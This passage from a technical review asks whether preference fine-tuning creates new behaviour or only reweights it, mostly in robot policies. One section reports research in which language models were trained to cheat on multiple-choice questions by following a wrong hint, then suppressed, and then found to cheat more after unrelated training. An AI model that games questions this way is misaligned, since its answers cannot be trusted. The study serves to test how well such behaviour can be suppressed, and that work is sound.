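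If "absent" means a probability of zero, nearly any change to a softmax policy counts as reweighting. The selection view is then true by definition, and no experiment can test it. A useful test needs a threshold below which a behaviour counts as absent.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) counts a correct response as on a base language model's support if its probability shrinks no faster than polynomially as the response length $N$ grows. For a 100-token response, a probability of $1/N^2$ is one in ten thousand, whereas $1/2^N$ is less than one in $10^{30}$. Training can find the first response with a manageable number of samples but has almost no chance of finding the second.

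A threshold can also come from the number of attempts. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) call a question accessible to a model if its probability $s$ of answering correctly exceeds some small $\varepsilon$. In $n$ independent attempts, the chance of seeing at least one correct answer is

$$1 - (1 - s)^n$$

Wu and colleagues compared language models before and after reinforcement learning, mostly with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question. One trained model solved 2,436 questions, including 48 that its base model never solved. The base model may still have been capable of solving those 48, because a model that fails 8,192 times in a row could have a true success rate as high as about one in 2,700, at 95% confidence. On one set of graph-colouring puzzles, training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, but the base model solved every puzzle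 when given 2,048 attempts.

The amount of training matters in the same way. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models on scripted puzzle games in which a key usually opens a chest. After the key had failed twice, the better choice was to switch to another tool, such as a hammer. When this switch appeared in at most 1 of 232 such decisions in the games, none of 90 reinforcement learning runs learned it. At the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned it when given four or eight times as much practice, so the first runs at that level had been too short for the models to learn from such a rare behaviour.

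More training does not always help. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), four methods earned no reward on a task that the base model never solved. Two of them still earned nothing after about five times as much training. All the methods succeeded in a setting where the base model started with a success rate of about 20%.

A practical threshold therefore supports the view that fine-tuning produces new behaviour, because fine-tuning can raise a behaviour's probability from below the threshold to above it. But whether a behaviour counts as new depends on the threshold, and so on how many times researchers run the pretrained policy.

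### Familiar actions in an unfamiliar order

A robot that can sheathe a knife and hand over a spoon may still never hand over a sheathed knife. Every demonstration of sheathing might end with the robot putting the knife in a drawer. To combine the two skills, the policy would have to keep holding the sheathed knife and turn towards a person, in a situation that no demonstration covered.

Demonstrator action coverage leaves this possibility open because it applies to one action at a time. A policy with $\gamma = 0.5$ gives every action at least half the demonstrator's probability. Over 20 steps, it could still be about a million times less likely than the demonstrator to produce a whole demonstrated trajectory, since $0.5^{20}$ is about one in a million. A policy can therefore produce every part of a behaviour but almost never the whole, as in the simulated kitchen, where the pretrained arm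 never completed three subtasks in an episode.

In a related case, from one run of the puzzle experiment, the model never tried the hammer on a particular obstacle during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching tools there rose by 93 percentage points. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues attribute this to a general habit of trying the other tool after a failure, which the model had learned and applied to an obstacle where it had never succeeded. The model had used both the hammer and the habit elsewhere, but had not combined them on this obstacle.

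Whether such cases count as selection depends on the unit of behaviour. They favour the selection view if the unit is a single action or a general skill, because pretraining supplied the parts, but they favour the view that fine-tuning produces new behaviour if the unit is a whole trajectory. Reviewers usually compare trajectories, and a person receiving a knife cares whether the robot sheathes it first, not whether it could have done so while tidying a drawer. The trajectory is therefore the more useful unit for judging what the robot will do.

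### Out of reach of noise steering

Noise steering can search for rare behaviours in a diffusion or flow policy without changing its weights. Suppose a flow policy has learned to turn standard normal noise $z$ into a wrist angle of $5z$ degrees. If the sheath requires a turn of 60 degrees, the policy needs $z = 12$. Random sampling would produce a value that large less than once in $10^{32}$ draws, but a steering network could supply it.

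If developers limit the steering network to values between −3 and 3, the wrist can turn by at most 15 degrees and the sheath is out of reach. In an ideal flow policy with a smooth velocity, every possible action can be produced from some starting noise, so the actions steering can reach depend on how unusual the noise is allowed to be. A real network may also behave unpredictably on noise unlike any in its training.

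Wagenmaker and colleagues tested steering on seven of the LIBERO kitchen tasks. Steering failed when they started from ordinary cloning or from cloning with uniform noise, but it worked from PostBC. The pretrained policies had similar success rates, 11.4% for cloning and 12.3% for PostBC. The cloned policy may have been unable to produce the necessary actions, or the steering network may have failed to find the right noise.

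When someone can demonstrate the wanted movement, researchers could distinguish these explanations by searching for noise that makes the frozen policy reproduce each demonstrated action. If a thorough search finds none, the policy probably cannot make the movement within the permitted range of noise. If preference fine-tuning then produced the movement without training on the demonstration, that would be the strongest evidence for new behaviour, because defenders of the selection view could no longer say that the pretrained policy only needed the right starting noise.

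## Training towards a behaviour that is rare or missing

Reviewers can only prefer a behaviour that appears in a rollout. If the pretrained policy rarely produces the wanted behaviour, most of the reviewers' labels concern other behaviours. Developers then have to make the wanted behaviour appear more often or bring it in from outside the policy.

### How often a rare behaviour reaches a reviewer

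If a policy shows a behaviour in a share $p$ of its rollouts, then on average $np$ of $n$ independent rollouts will show it, and the probability that none do is $(1-p)^n$. If two rollouts are drawn at random for comparison, the probability that exactly one shows the behaviour is $2p(1-p)$.

| Rate of the behaviour | Average count in 200 rollouts | Chance that 200 rollouts miss it | Random pairs that set it against something else |
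|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | less than one in a billion | 18% |
| 1% | 2 | 13% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 82% | 0.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.02 | 98% | 0.02% |

Suppose reviewers would most like the knife robot to lay the knife on the table, which it does in 0.1% of rollouts. Developers collect 400 rollouts and randomly group them into 200 pairs. About 96 pairs compare a handle-first handover with a blade-first one, and nearly all the others show two handovers of the same kind. There is a 67% chance that no pair includes a rollout where the robot lays the knife on the table.

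In that case, the labels only rank the other behaviours against each other. Reviewers prefer handle-first to blade-first handovers, and between two handle-first rollouts they may prefer the steadier or quicker one. The Bradley-Terry model fits these labels equally well whatever reward it assigns to the table handover. Likelihood displacement may still change how often the robot uses the table, but the change will not reflect the reviewers' preferences.

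One or two appearances of the behaviour help only a little, because reviewers make mistakes. If they mislabel 10% of comparisons, there is a 19% chance that at least one of two labels is wrong. Developers can get more comparisons from the same rollouts by choosing the pairs deliberately. If 2 of 200 rollouts show the behaviour, pairing each of them with the 198 that don't gives 396 comparisons. But these still contain only two examples of the behaviour, so the policy may learn accidental details of those examples, such as where the knife was lying.

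The table below lists the main remedies, starting with those that add the least information from outside the policy. Training remains preference fine-tuning as long as the policy produces the desired movement and people or programs only judge it. If the movement comes from outside the policy, the training amounts to teaching by demonstration, even if its loss compares pairs.

| Remedy | Source of the wanted movement | What kind of training it is |
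|---|---|---|
| Sampling more, or at a higher temperature | The policy | Preference fine-tuning |
| Imitating the policy's best rollouts | The policy | Preference fine-tuning in a broad sense |
| Preferred examples from outside | A person or another policy | Demonstration with a preference loss |
| Corrections during execution | Mostly a person | Mostly demonstration |
| Exploration with a reward | The policy, by trial and error | Reinforcement learning, and preference fine-tuning only if preferences supply the reward |
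| New demonstrations or broader pretraining | A person or another policy | Demonstration |

### Sampling more

The simplest remedy is to run the policy more often. If a rollout takes 30 seconds, a robot needs about 25 hours for the 3,000 rollouts that give a 95% chance of seeing at least one table handover. Simulation is faster, and a program can score the results so that people don't have to watch them all.

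*OffSeeker* (2026) describes this approach for a language agent that carries out research tasks. The agent attempted each task several times, and the training pairs matched each of its two highest-scoring attempts with each of its two lowest-scoring ones. Removing pairs with equal scores left about 21,000. Because the pairs use the highest-scoring attempts, they include a rare good attempt whenever one occurs. However, a task contributes no pairs if every attempt scores the same, so tasks the agent always fails can drop out of training.

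For behaviour policies, the closest example is the traffic model in *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback*. Tian and Goel sampled 64 rollouts per scene, ranked them by how closely they matched what the recorded road users did, and treated the closest 16 as preferred and the farthest 16 as rejected. Training on these pairs raised the model's realism score from 0.721 to 0.739. A behaviour that occurs in 1% of rollouts has a 47% chance of appearing in a sample of 64, and one that occurs in 0.1% has a 6% chance, so the gain probably came from behaviours that were already fairly common. Training on too few comparisons, one for every two scenes, moved the model away from its reference policy and made it less realistic.

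Developers can also raise the sampling temperature $T$, which changes each probability $p$ to $p^{1/T}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. If the knife robot made a single choice among complete behaviours, $T = 2$ would raise the table handover from 0.1% to 2.2%. But a real policy makes many choices, and the temperature affects all of them. Suppose a task requires 20 correct choices, each between two options, and the policy chooses correctly 95% of the time. It completes the task in 36% of rollouts. At $T = 2$, it chooses correctly 81% of the time and completes the task in only 1.6% of rollouts. The robot may choose the table more often but drop the knife on the way. Posterior behavioural cloning limits this damage by adding variety mainly where the demonstrations leave doubt about which action to take.

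### Imitating the best rollouts

In self-training, developers score the policy's rollouts, keep the best ones and train the policy to imitate them. If they keep the top 20% and the wanted behaviour always scores well enough to be kept, each round multiplies its share by five. A behaviour that appears in 1% of rollouts would reach 5% after one round and 25% after two. If the behaviour is absent from the sample, the policy has no examples of it to imitate.

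This step fixed training for the right jump pad in *Bleeding Edge*, but it did little for the traffic model. When Tian and Goel had the model imitate its 32 best rollouts, its realism score rose only from 0.721 to 0.723, even though they picked those rollouts with the same ranking that had worked well with pairs. Imitation also made the low-ranked rollouts more likely. Tian and Goel suggest this happened because good and bad rollouts came from the same distribution. Self-training needs no rejected examples, but without them it has no way to reduce faults that good and bad rollouts both tend to have.

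### Preferred examples from outside the policy

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) defines on-policy pairs as those from the policy in training or a recent version of it. Off-policy pairs come from elsewhere, such as human demonstrations or a stronger model, so they can include a behaviour that the policy never produces. For a robot, that behaviour has to come from a person or another policy that can control a similar body.

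DPO may fail to teach the new behaviour even then. Suppose the knife robot sheathes the knife once in a million rollouts, instead of never. A person demonstrates this, and developers pair the demonstration with one of the robot's blade-first rollouts. In a simple softmax over whole behaviours, each DPO step raises the sheath's score and lowers the blade-first score by the same amount. After each score has moved by 3, the probabilities are:

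| Behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Handle-first | 60% | 96.6% |
| Blade-first | 39.9% | 3.2% |
| Lays the knife on the table | 0.1% | 0.16% |
| Puts the knife in a sheath first | 0.0001% | 0.003% |

The sheath is now about 400 times more likely relative to blade-first, and the loss has fallen as much as it would have if the sheath had started at 30%. In practice, the robot has only stopped offering the blade. To bring the sheath to 95%, each score would have to move by about 16. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight DPO gives the pair would by then be less than a tenth of its starting value, so progress would be slow.

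*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) similarly analyses off-policy DPO as supervised training with an added negative learning rate for rejected responses. Rafailov and colleagues avoid the problem by first training the model to imitate the preferred examples, but then the imitation teaches the new behaviour, rather than DPO.

In the traffic experiments, Tian and Goel compared off-policy and on-policy pairs. They trained one version of the model on off-policy pairs, with recorded demonstrations as the preferred examples and the model's own rollouts as the rejected ones. They trained another on the same number of comparisons among the model's own rollouts. The version trained on demonstrations had a realism score of 0.720, slightly below the reference model's, while the version trained only on rollouts scored 0.739. The version trained on demonstrations also ranked good rollouts above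 bad ones only 52% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, compared with 84% for the version trained only on rollouts.

The sheath example failed because the preferred behaviour was too unlikely, but here the model had already trained on the preferred examples, so they were very likely from the start. Further training mainly raised their probability and changed the rollouts little. In the garment-folding experiment, where the preferred demonstrations were new to the model, DPO did no better on average than imitating them.

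More comparisons exist for language models. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?*, trained three models on either an existing set of answers or the model's own answers, with the same program labelling both. They measured how often a judge preferred each model's answers to a set of reference answers, after adjusting for length:

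| Model | Before | After off-policy pairs | After on-policy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that a model benefits first from varied examples and later from high-quality examples it generated itself. Zephyr's results support this. After a first round of training on off-policy pairs, a second round added 12.5 points with on-policy pairs but only 3.0 with more off-policy pairs.

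*InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a similar division. A base Mistral model learned more from a much stronger model's answers than from its own, whereas instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma did better with their own. This fits the sampling arithmetic, because a weak model rarely writes a good answer and learns little from comparing two poor ones.

The kind of task may matter too. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) proposes that on-policy pairs help mostly where an answer is objectively right or wrong, as in mathematics, and make little difference in creative writing. Many robot tasks also clearly succeed or fail, which would favour on-policy pairs once the policy sometimes succeeds. But these language-model studies measured general answer quality, so they are only indirect evidence about adding a missing behaviour.

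### Human corrections during execution

A person can also take control when the robot goes wrong and show it what to do from there. Xia, Yang and colleagues used such corrections to train OpenVLA in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (2025). They began with 300 demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks, and collected 50 more trajectories per task with an operator ready to intervene. They labelled the operator's actions desirable and the robot's last ten actions before each intervention undesirable. This can mislabel sound actions, since the mistake may have begun partway through those ten.

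A robot that has knocked over a cup cannot easily return to the same situation to try a different action, so Xia and colleagues did not use preference pairs. They instead adapted KTO, the method from the garment experiments that learns from single examples labelled good or bad. The usual loss also treats all of OpenVLA's wrong action buckets alike, even though a wrist angle one bucket away from the operator's is nearly right. They therefore gave more weight to desirable actions that the policy predicted badly, and to undesirable actions that were close to what it would still do.

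Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy*, found a way to obtain pairs. While a person controls the robot, their system also asks the policy what it would have done, without carrying out the answer. This gives a human action $a^+$ and a robot action $a^-$ for the same observation. Instead of treating $a^+$ as the only right answer, they accept any action $a$ in the set

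$$\{a : \|a - a^+\| \le r\,\|a^+ - a^-\|\}$$

where $r$ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the person turns the wrist to 60 degrees, the robot would have turned it to 20, and $r$ is 0.5. Any angle from 40 to 80 degrees is then acceptable. If the robot later proposes 50 degrees and the person again chooses 60, the new set runs only from 55 to 65. The training target therefore gets more precise as the policy improves.

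Li and colleagues train the policy by letting it generate action sequences and, after every denoising step, replacing any action outside the acceptable set with the person's action. The policy then learns to imitate the result. The method therefore combines selection with demonstration, because it reweights acceptable actions the policy already produces and teaches it the person's movement where it produces none.

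They compared it with plain imitation of the corrections and with imitation plus a DPO loss. A program played the teacher in four simulated tasks, and in one condition they added random noise to its corrections. The average success rates were:

| Training | Accurate corrections | Noisy corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 87.8% | 71.1% |
| Imitation plus DPO | 69.1% | 62.1% |
| Set supervision | 91.8% | 86.5% |

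DPO made imitation worse, reducing success with accurate corrections from 93.4% to 51.8% on a task in which two arms lift an object together. Li and colleagues suggest that a pair only ranks two action sequences and barely constrains what else the policy can produce. The set instead specifies where the policy's actions should be.

They also tested a real robot that had to push a T-shaped block into a U-shaped one. The hard starting positions required at least five changes of contact between robot and block. After pretraining on 50 demonstrations, the policy failed all 40 hard trials, though its true success rate could have been as high as 7%. They then added 40 episodes with human corrections. With this data, set supervision solved 35 of 40 hard trials and plain imitation solved 23, so the person's movements explain much of the gain. The pretrained policy had solved 23 of 40 trials from easier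 positions, so it already had some of the pushing skills that the hard positions required.

Corrections require a person's constant attention. In Li and colleagues' system, each correction must also last at least one full action sequence. Corrections can fail when a task depends on speed or exact timing. Dong and colleagues found that imitation with human corrections reduced success at a pool shot from 23 to 14 trials out of 30, although it slightly raised the average across their eight tasks.

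### Exploration with a reward

In online reinforcement learning, the policy can discover the movement without a demonstration. But if the reward is given only for success, the policy learns nothing until it first succeeds. At 30 seconds per rollout, a behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of rollouts takes about eight hours to appear on average, and one that occurs in one in a million takes nearly a year.

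This is why Dong and colleagues gave demonstrations to a weak policy before starting online training. For comparison, they ran a system that learns from scratch with human help. It picked up a cube in none of 30 trials after the standard amount of practice, and in 27 after additional practice. They also tried noise steering on four tasks, where it succeeded in an average of 19 out of 30 trials, almost the same as the starting policy's 18.8. Their own method succeeded in all 30, but it used human corrections, which noise steering could not, so the difference was not due to exploration alone. People also had to reset the scene between many attempts.

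Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, moved the exploration into a simulator. This avoids most of the robot time, but the simulator takes work to build. They first trained each model on 20 to 50 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones per task. They then ran reinforcement learning in the simulator, rewarding success while still training the model to imitate the real demonstrations. For π0.5, average success on four real tasks rose from 45.9% before reinforcement learning to 66.1% after.

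OpenVLA failed all 20 trials of opening a real drawer after imitation learning, but succeeded in 35% of them after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may have made a partly learned movement more reliable rather than created a missing behaviour, because the model had already seen real and simulated demonstrations of the task. When Shi and colleagues left out the simulated demonstrations, the policy still had almost no success after more than three million steps of practice, so exploration could not replace those demonstrations.

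It can also teach a behaviour that works only in the simulator. Without real demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded in 6.3% of attempts to pick up and place a real object.

### New demonstrations and generated pretraining data

The most direct remedy is to demonstrate the behaviour and retrain the policy. Suppose the knife robot learned from 1,000 handovers, none of them with a sheath. Adding 53 sheath demonstrations would make them 5% of the data. If the cloned policy reproduced that share, preference fine-tuning with a reward gap of $4\beta$ would raise it to 74%. A modest number of demonstrations can thus make a missing behaviour available for preference fine-tuning to select, provided the cloned policy learns it.

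Collecting more demonstrations may not be the most efficient use of time. On the real drawer task, Shi and colleagues collected up to 200 demonstrations, but imitation alone did no better with them than their reinforcement learning method did with far fewer.

Another option is to generate pretraining data with reinforcement learning. The rollouts of a policy trained only for success usually add little variety because of mode collapse. To address this, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce*, first trained an encoder to sort the states in human demonstrations into three patterns. They then trained a small policy to imitate whichever pattern was specified, and improved each pattern separately by reinforcement learning with a reward only for success. In one task, the robot learned to turn a book either clockwise or anticlockwise before putting it in a holder.

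Yang and colleagues did not give the policy a bonus for variety during the last stage. Such a bonus depends on a classifier that recognises the patterns, which is unreliable in situations it has not seen. The robot would lose the bonus whenever it explored, and might learn to reach for several different wrong objects. Longhini and colleagues preserved more routes with such a bonus, but their policies started with a high success rate in that task.

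They used the small policies to generate data for 90 simulated tasks, pretrained two VLAs on it, and briefly fine-tuned them on human demonstrations of new tasks. These are the average success rates on the new tasks:

| Robot pretraining data | π0 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 5.9% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 13.5% | 9.4% |
| Several patterns per task | 16.5% | 16.7% |

The last two rows had about the same amount of data, so the variety itself seems to have helped. However, all the rates are low, and the improvement for π0 is small. The patterns also came from human demonstrations. Reinforcement learning made them more reliable and produced many more examples, but the encoder could not have found the sheath pattern if no demonstrator had used a sheath.

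## Whether unwanted behaviours survive preference fine-tuning

If preference fine-tuning only reweights what a policy already does, it can make an unsafe behaviour rare but cannot remove it. Under the reweighting formula, a reward gap of $4\beta$ against blade-first handovers reduces them from 39.9% of the knife robot's rollouts to about 1.2%. A robot that passed 50 knives a day would still offer the blade about four times a week, and might do so much more often if its surroundings changed.

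### Low rates and latent modes

Suppose two fine-tuned robots each offer the blade in 1% of test handovers. The first does so 1% of the time wherever it finds the knife. The second does so 0.1% of the time when it takes the knife from a table and 90% of the time when it takes it from a drawer, and 1% of the tests use the drawer. Its overall rate is

$$0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.9 \approx 0.01$$

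In a kitchen where half the knives come from a drawer, the first robot still offers the blade 1% of the time, compared with 45% for the second.

If the tests had used only the table, the second robot would have looked ten times safer than the first. If its rate of blade-first handovers at the table had been slightly lower, the behaviour would have been a latent mode, which the policy can still produce but ordinary rollouts no longer show. Repeating the same tests gives a better estimate of a low rate, but finding a latent mode requires testing under changed conditions.

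### How behaviour uncloning works

Wang and colleagues, who trained the robot that learned to pass a knife both ways, measured how much of an unwanted mode remains after several kinds of training. Their own method, mode redirection (MoRE), edits a trained policy so that it stops using the unwanted mode. It needs a mode label for each trajectory rather than comparisons, so it is not preference fine-tuning in the usual sense. But they also tested a preference method, contrastive preference learning (CPL), on the same tasks.

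MoRE first trains a small classifier to recognise the mode from the original policy's internal features or predicted actions. It then freezes the classifier and trains the policy with two losses:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{wanted}}\,[L_{\text{BC}}(x)] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{unwanted, gated}}\left[-\log \sum_{m \in S} q(m \mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a labelled sample of behaviour, $S$ is the set of acceptable modes, and $q(m \mid x)$ is the probability the classifier assigns to mode $m$. The first term, the retain loss, is ordinary imitation of wanted behaviour, which keeps the robot competent. The second, the redirect loss, changes the policy so that the classifier detects an acceptable mode where it used to detect an unwanted one. The constant $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. Developers discard the classifier afterwards, so the edited policy runs as fast as the original.

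A gate limits the redirect loss to moments when the robot has not yet committed to the unwanted mode. It admits a sample only if the classifier gives the sample's own mode a probability below 0.5. Early in a blade-first handover, the classifier might give blade-first 45% and handle-first 55%, so the redirect loss applies. Once the blade points at the person, blade-first might get 98%, so the gate excludes the sample. Wang and colleagues reason that redirecting the robot so late would rarely change the mode and would probably spoil the movement.

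One experiment tested the two losses separately on a simulated four-legged robot that could take a left or a right route. With the retain loss alone, the robot always finished but took the unwanted route in 51% of rollouts, so brief extra training on good examples did not eliminate that behaviour. With the redirect loss alone, it failed 47% of the time. On another task, removing the gate reduced success from 80.7% to 72.7%.

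### What remained after training

Four simulated tasks used diffusion policies. In Push-T and Push-Wall the robot could go left or right, in Push-Pillars it had four routes, and the fourth task was the walking robot. Wang and colleagues made each mode the wanted one in turn and averaged the results. They report how often the robot finished the task at all and how often it finished in the wanted mode. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives the share of rollouts that finished in an unwanted mode. In the table, that share comes first and the share of failed rollouts second:

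| Policy | Push-T | Push-Wall | Push-Pillars | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% / 0% | 37% / 26% | 64.5% / 14% | 50% / 0% |
| CPL | 3.7% / 6% | 2.3% / 47% | 7.5% / 43% | 13% / 19.3% |
| Guidance at run time | 50.3% / 0% | 1.3% / 28.7% | 27.2% / 38.5% | 49.7% / 0% |
| MoRE | 0.4% / 1.3% | 0% / 19.3% | 8.4% / 19.3% | 0.4% / 15.3% |
| Retraining on filtered data | 0% / 0% | 0% / 22% | 2.5% / 25% | 0% / 0% |

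CPL made the unwanted modes much rarer but did not eliminate them in any task. When the left route was wanted, the walking robot still went right in about 21% of rollouts. On Push-Wall, only 2.3% of rollouts used the unwanted mode after CPL, but 47% now failed. Wang and colleagues ran CPL with its default settings, so careful tuning might have improved the results.

The remaining risk is hard to judge because failed rollouts count towards neither figure. A robot that thrusts a knife blade-first at someone and then drops it has failed the task, so the rollout would not add to the unwanted share. The true rate of unwanted behaviour could therefore be higher than the first figure in each cell.

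Averages can also hide a high failure rate for a single target. MoRE's 8.4% average on Push-Pillars came almost entirely from one of the four routes. When that route was the target, 28% of rollouts finished by another route, compared with at most 3.3% for each of the other targets. CPL had the same problem with that route, at 23%. Something about the route seems to have made it hard to select with either method.

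More unwanted behaviour remained when Wang and colleagues edited the VLA π0.5. They also accepted more than one route. The figures below are again the shares of rollouts that ended in an unwanted mode. Some of the figures for the original policy are derived from its completion rate and the number of modes.

| Task | Acceptable modes | Original | MoRE | Filtered retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-Wall | 1 of 2 | 41% | 7% | 0% |
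| Push-Pillars | 1 of 4 | 61.5% | 28% | 2% |
| Push-Pillars | 2 of 4 | 41% | 17.7% | 2.4% |
| Push-Pillars | 3 of 4 | 20.5% | 10.5% | 1% |

Wang and colleagues mention that earlier pretraining may have biased π0.5 towards certain modes. The design of the edit may be another reason. In a diffusion policy, the classifier takes the network's predicted action as input, so the redirect loss acts directly on the movement. In π0.5, the classifier takes as input only the vision-language model's representation, before the action expert turns it into movement. The redirect loss can therefore change that representation but not the action expert, which only the retain loss trains. The action expert may still produce the old movement from the altered representation.

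The edited diffusion policies never finished in an unwanted mode in 130 real-robot rollouts over three tasks, including placing a bottle and moving round an obstacle. The edited π0.5 policies still sometimes did in the knife handover. After an edit towards handle-first, the robot completed 12 of 20 handovers handle-first and 3 blade-first, and failed the other 5. After an edit in the opposite direction, it also completed 3 handovers in the unwanted mode. A 15% chance of being offered the blade would be unacceptable in a home, and Wang and colleagues say that MoRE is not "a certified safety layer".

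### How a suppressed mode could return

All these tests used the conditions in which the policies had learned their tasks, with new but similar starting positions. They show how common the unwanted modes remained in those conditions, but not whether a mode that had disappeared could return.

An unusual starting position could bring back an unwanted behaviour. Preference pairs cover only some of the situations a robot will meet, and the policy may revert to its pretrained behaviour elsewhere, as the second robot did with the drawer. A reworded instruction could have the same effect on a VLA. If every comparison followed the request "hand me the knife", the labels don't show how the robot should respond to "pass that over here". Some VLAs already handle rewording poorly on the tasks they were trained for.

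A disturbance can bring out an unwanted behaviour that fine-tuning has made rare. The probability of a blade-first handover is the probability that the robot starts to turn the blade towards the person, multiplied by the probability that it carries on once it has started. Suppose fine-tuning reduces the first probability from 40% to 1% and leaves the second at 95%. Blade-first handovers then fall from 38% to about 1% of all handovers. But if the knife slips in the gripper and the blade swings towards the person, the robot is already partway through the unwanted motion, and it carries on 95% of the time.

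Training can leave the second probability high because a policy that rarely starts the motion gets little practice getting out of it. MoRE's gate may make this worse, since it removes the redirect loss once the motion has started. The edited weights still control the robot at that point, so it may recover anyway, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether it does.

Later fine-tuning could unintentionally undo the change. Suppose developers next train the knife robot to be quicker, and blade-first handovers are quicker because the robot does not have to turn the knife round. If speed gives these handovers an advantage of $4\beta$, their probability under the formula rises from 1.2% back to 39.9%.

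We found no tests of suppressed modes in preference-tuned robot policies under disturbances, reworded instructions, new kinds of starting position or later fine-tuning. The closest evidence comes from language and image models, and from one study of a robot model whose weights were stored at lower precision.

### Tests of return in other models

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained language models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. They then suppressed the cheating and measured it again after further training. The cheating rate is the share of questions where a model answered correctly without the hint but gave the suggested wrong answer with it. One suppression method was supervised fine-tuning on honest answers. Another was GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that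 compares several answers to the same question; here the right answer earned a reward of 1 and the suggested one −1.

They then trained the models on 6,000 reasoning examples that had nothing to do with cheating. These are the cheating rates for GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters:

| Method | Before suppression | After suppression | After unrelated training |
|---|---|---|---|
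| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.3% | 5.9% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 70.3% | 6.6% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 70.3% | 2.0% | 4.1% |

Unrelated training roughly doubled the cheating rate in every case, although the rate stayed well below the 26.1% of the model that had never learned to cheat. The effect was not general. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, cheated only 4% to 5% of the time after the same further training, whichever method had suppressed the habit. In another experiment, GPT-OSS-20B began giving harmful replies after training on insecure code. Once training had suppressed that behaviour, reasoning examples hardly revived it. The habits had also been added artificially to finished models, and a behaviour learned in pretraining may be harder or easier to suppress.

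PEARL, a method from He and colleagues, trains a model to recover after it has begun to cheat. It saves cheating answers from the original model, cuts each one off at a random point, and has the model continue from there. It rewards continuations that reach the right answer, and it mixes this practice with ordinary answers that the model writes from scratch. The idea came partly from older work on imitation learning, which held that a policy should train in the situations its own mistakes lead to. For the knife robot, developers could start some rollouts with the blade already swinging towards the person and reward the robot for turning it away.

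Image generators are relevant because they use the same denoising process as diffusion policies. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) tested seven methods for erasing a concept from an image generator and found that later fine-tuning could bring the concept back, even when the user asked for something else. One model from which cars had been erased drew a car when asked for an aeroplane. Four of the methods had this fault in at least one test, and three appeared robust. For one method, the problem grew sharply as more concepts were erased. An erased mode in a diffusion policy could conceivably reappear in the same way during an unrelated task, but the tests covered only images.

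The robot evidence comes from Ranjan and Polyzou (2026), in *VLA-Forget*. They removed unwanted behaviours from OpenVLA and then compressed the model by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that it runs on a smaller computer. Rounding can cancel a small edit. If the compressed model stores weights in steps of 0.1, then 0.42 and 0.44 both become 0.4, and an edit that moved a weight from one to the other disappears. The table shows how often the robot behaved unsafely when prompted towards the unwanted behaviour:

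| Method | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative preference optimisation | 8% | 10% | 13% |
| Gradient ascent | 5% | 12% | 16% |
| VLA-Forget | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| Selective editing of important weights (SalUn) | 12% | 8% | 10% |

Negative preference optimisation resembles DPO but uses only rejected examples. Its unsafe rate rose by 5 points when the model was compressed to 4 bits, more than the usual variation of 1 to 3 points between training runs, so compression seems to have restored some of the unwanted behaviour. SalUn's unsafe rate fell, although Ranjan and Polyzou conclude that compression weakened forgetting in every method. They leave open whether their own method removes the underlying knowledge or mainly suppresses its expression.

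### What preference training changes inside a network

If suppressed behaviour can return, the network must have kept some of what produces it. Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for it in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, after DPO had taught the model to avoid toxic language. Some layers of a transformer compute

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

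where $x$ is the model's internal state, $\sigma$ is a fixed function, the vector $k_i$ determines how strongly unit $i$ responds to that state, and $v_i$ is what the unit then adds to it. Lee and colleagues found units whose $v_i$ made swear words and insults more likely.

DPO on about 6,000 pairs reduced the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, yet the toxic $v_i$ and all the other weights hardly changed. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in $x$ that lowered $k_i \cdot x$, so the toxic units responded less. Lee and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty is why training bypassed these units instead of removing them. They and other researchers have shown that deliberate intervention can bring back behaviour that such training suppressed.

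Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that this explanation accounts for only a small part of the effect. In pretrained versions of GPT-2 and three newer models, they set each of the 256 units most closely associated with toxicity to its average activity after DPO. The resulting drop in toxicity was only 2.5% to 24% as large as the drop from DPO, depending on the model.

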